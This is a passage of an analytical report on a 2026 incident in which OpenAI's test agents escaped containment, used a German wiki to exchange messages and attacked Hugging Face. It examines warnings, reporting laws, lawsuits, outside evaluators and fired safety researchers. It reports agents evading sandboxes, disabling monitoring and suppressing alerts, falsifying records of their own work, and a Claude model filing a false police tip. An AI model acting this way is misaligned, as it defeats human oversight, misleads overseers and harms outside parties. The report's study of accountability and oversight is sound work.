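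These cases suggest that OpenAI could be slow to believe people who reported problems but would act once they had persuaded someone senior. Disbelief therefore explains the June and July decisions somewhat better than indifference to danger does. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne, reports that some staff raised concerns about the company's general security practices before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Those concerns don't show that anyone had warned about agents escaping from tests.

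### Was there another warning in June?

In September outside researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used an abandoned German wiki to communicate for weeks, leaving nearly 20,000 posts. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and tried to cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal asked the company when it had found out.

If they are right, OpenAI had a warning before the restart that isn't in its technical report. The leaders' reported ignorance on 5 July would also be harder to accept, because someone at the company would have known that agents were communicating on an outside website and thought it serious enough to intervene. But that person may not have told the leaders.

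Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't address the claim about executives. In its public statement, the company did not say what it had known or when. Because Reuters published the story in September, "for weeks" could refer to a discovery made after the attack. The employees' statements therefore support the claim that OpenAI delayed telling the public, but they do not establish that it had this warning before 7 July.

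### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's policy now calls for caution when there is doubt, as Anthropic's rule for safety levels does.

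OpenAI describes this rule as applying to severe alerts from its reasoning monitors. The June alert came from a network security tool, so the rule may not have covered it. If it had, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to pause the test, because their investigation had confirmed that the agents were misusing the server. OpenAI should make sure that the rule covers alerts from both sources.

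凤凰网 reports that in September OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns.

That decision shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to give up a release when they took a warning seriously. Perhaps they were just as willing in June but didn't believe the agents were dangerous. But by September the company had accidentally attacked another firm and was answering questions from Congress, so ignoring its researchers had become much riskier.

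## What regulators and outside evaluators learned and did in 2026

OpenAI decided what to disclose about the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. Regulators can sometimes force a company to report an incident or hand over documents, and outside evaluators can see records that the public can't. By early December 2026 both had learned a good deal about what the agents did but, as far as is publicly known, neither had obtained the staff messages that would show why the tests continued.

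### What companies had to report

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much like California's | "Serious incidents" |
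| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Powers | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Since 2 August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

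OpenAI signed the whole EU code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

These laws mostly apply once harm has occurred. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The company knew of no injury or break-in, so it probably had no duty to tell any government, and regulators missed the warning as a result.

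### Tests on models inside a company

SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, whether or not the developer releases them, so it could apply to OpenAI's internal research model. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. In Dahl's terms, such a summary is a strategic warning, so officials would not learn from it that agents had escaped that week.

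KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack to California, partly because the law, SB 53, covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This seems right, since the attack is not known to have hurt anyone, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

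KQED's other reason, that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, is weaker. The exclusion applies only to the category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only to tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, but the agents also tried to falsify records of their own work. California would still have to show that this deception was evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult.

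A later discovery may fit the category better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If any agent used deception to do this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for tests.

#### The dispute over the EU's rules

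In Europe, the dispute is over whether the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents covers models that are not on the market. The Next Web reads the duty as starting only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees about this attack but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

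The exemption is harder to apply here because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. But if an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face by itself, OpenAI would have had nothing to report to the AI Office under the narrow reading, although the damage would have been the same. Companies often run their riskiest tests on unreleased models, so the narrow reading would leave a large gap in reporting.

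OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but by mid-September it had not filed a formal report on another incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outside researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If OpenAI believed this, it did not consider the incident serious, and the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

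Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported that its agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv writes that it did not, while The Next Web cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the Commission had received a report. The two outlets could be describing different dates, because the spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report. The code's deadlines also fit this incident poorly, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm on the wiki.

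### How governments responded to the attack

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack before OpenAI's role was public, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). These were the main official steps afterwards:

| 2026 | Authority | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve records and stop some hacking tests |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena |
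| September | California | Opened an investigation and served a subpoena on the 30th |
| October | European Commission | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |
| Early December | European Commission | Was still assessing both companies' replies |

Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes the 15 attorneys general as Republicans. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of material. One covers any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. That would include the emails, reported by The New York Times eight weeks later, in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. If OpenAI deleted such emails after receiving the letter, a court could punish it for destroying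 evidence.

The attorneys general also wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees struggled to keep up with the volume of data. These are good reasons to investigate, but the letter doesn't date the notes or the disconnections or identify anyone who knew about them, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders had been warned.

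The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, which has more legal force than a letter. In Washington, the known response has mostly been questions sent to OpenAI by members of Congress. The attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI, but any FBI investigation could remain secret for a long time.

#### Lack of a report, of power or of will

The Office of Emergency Services has taken no publicly known action. This may be because SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to send it a report, and because the attorney general is responsible for enforcement. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent one voluntarily. Starting in 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, which may help a little.

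Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. In Anthropic's incident, Claude models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission had been informed, but it could not yet fine either company because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

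The AI Office then took until October to send formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office first found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. This explains some of the delay and suggests that it wasn't simply due to a lack of will.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Legal experts had questioned this interpretation in October. If the Commission's own lawyers shared the experts' doubts, a slow start may have reflected uncertainty about its powers, but its public statements don't show whether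 the lawyers had such doubts.

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the two sides signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. An investigator should ask whether the committee reviewed the unreleased research model and whether Bonta's office ever checked.

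### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Everything in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is an allegation that no court has tested.

Bonta's most relevant allegation for attribution is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Some news coverage dropped the words "or missed". Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, writes that OpenAI allegedly "ignored obvious signs". This implies that the company saw the signs and disregarded them, while Bonta's wording leaves open whether anyone understood them.

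The "or" may be cautious drafting by lawyers who don't yet have the internal messages. It could also be accurate, because the responders on 27 June knew about the agents' message board and let the test continue, while the leaders on 5 July reportedly did not grasp it. The allegation would be useful for attribution only if it identified each sign and the people who saw it.

Elsewhere, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew much more. The complaint accuses the company of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of testing models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models were good at hacking, since it was measuring that ability. But people can know that a model is dangerous and still believe that the test environment will contain it. Proving that OpenAI deliberately failed to act would require evidence that someone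 doubted the containment and went ahead anyway.

#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

How much the figure counts against the July decisions depends on when OpenAI discovered each incident. If staff knew of 60 harmless escapes before July, they would have had strong evidence that OpenAI's test environments did not reliably contain agents, but also a reason to expect the next escape to be harmless. That experience could explain why the responders in June did not consider the agents dangerous. If OpenAI instead found most of the 80 incidents when it searched its records after the attack, no one could have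 treated them as warnings at the time.

The difference between 80 and 27 is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have held back the worst cases, or it may have left out trivial ones, such as an agent that opened a forbidden web page and stopped. A list of the incidents that gave the date of each, the harm it caused and who discovered it would settle this. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

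According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These messages are poor evidence for attribution because their writers already knew what the company wanted to say. The internal discussion of the 27 June alert would be much better evidence. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding that discussion, such as protecting its lawyers' advice, so withholding it is by itself only weak evidence that its contents are damaging.

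#### What California has to prove

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not directly under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts applying it generally ask whether a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, and don't require proof that the company intended to deceive anyone. Bonta could therefore win on OpenAI's promises about secure testing without showing that its leaders understood any of the warnings.

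A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares, and proving one may require more evidence of what the defendant knew. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing it was hazardous. If the court applies a similar standard to OpenAI, it will have to decide whether knowing that the models were dangerous is enough, or whether the company had to know that its test environment was failing.

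The state is asking for repayment of money, surrender of profits, $2,500 from each defendant per violation, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The penalty depends largely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each of a million misled Californians, they would owe $5 billion. The company's incentives therefore depend more on what it told the public than on how it handled the warnings.

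#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

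The point about other labs is partly fair. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other labs' silence did not prove they had none. A company that discloses more can attract more lawsuits. But an industry-wide problem should have made OpenAI more alert. In these remarks, Pusateri also did not address the claim that staff ignored or missed signs. The reports he mentioned can't fully settle that claim either, because OpenAI wrote one of them and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the company responded.

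### Anthropic's false tip to the police

A smaller incident at Anthropic shows why investigators should separate delays in detecting a problem from delays in reporting it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed it in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

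That complaint combines the time Anthropic took to discover the tip with the time it took to tell the police. Suppose, with invented dates, that Claude sent the tip on 20 July and the police heard from Anthropic on 20 September. If Anthropic found the tip on 18 September, its monitoring had missed it for two months, but its staff then acted quickly. If Anthropic found it on 25 July, the monitoring had worked well, but staff waited eight weeks to tell the police. Better monitoring would address the first failure, and a deadline for notifying the people affected would address the second.

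The public accounts don't divide the two months this way, so they don't show whether anyone at Anthropic knowingly delayed. The laws in force probably did not require a report, because the tip injured nobody and did no serious harm. Anthropic called the impact of these incidents minimal, but it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests it took the warning seriously once it received it.

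### What outside evaluators could see

The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July. Wijk and colleagues noted gaps in the data they had received, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them more transcripts. They spent six days there altogether.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the discovery of the message board in May. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but the inquiry examined the agents' behaviour rather than staff decisions, so its report explains why an agent joined the attack but not why a responder let the test continue.

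METR has since negotiated broader access. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
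| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 agent messages and files | Six METR staff with access similar to an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the basic terms | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

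Redaction matters less if readers can tell what is missing. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they added that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

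Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't end their access, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Still, people already inside a company when a warning arrives can record what staff believe before anyone knows the outcome, which would greatly reduce hindsight bias.

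METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents. For the July attack, that would mean reading staff messages, interviewing the responders and finding out who approved restarting the tests. None of the announced terms clearly gives an evaluator the right to do this, though employee-like access might make it possible in practice.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

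Much of the evidence in such an investigation would come from employees who wrote down their concerns. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

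The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, which rule it broke and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety.

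In a letter, the three fired employees said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, other employees may decide it is safer to raise concerns in person than by email. Managers would then hear some of the same warnings, but a later investigator would find less evidence of them.

Invented figures show how this could mislead an inquiry. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that nobody was worried about a test, then finds no written warning. If worried employees write their concerns down 80% of the time, that chance rises to about 83%. If they do so only 40% of the time, it rises to about 63%, so the lack of a written warning is much weaker evidence in the company's favour.

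The law gives employees only partial protection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not extend that protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. In August the 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to make sure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing. Whether that request covers the three researchers depends on what they disclosed and to whom.
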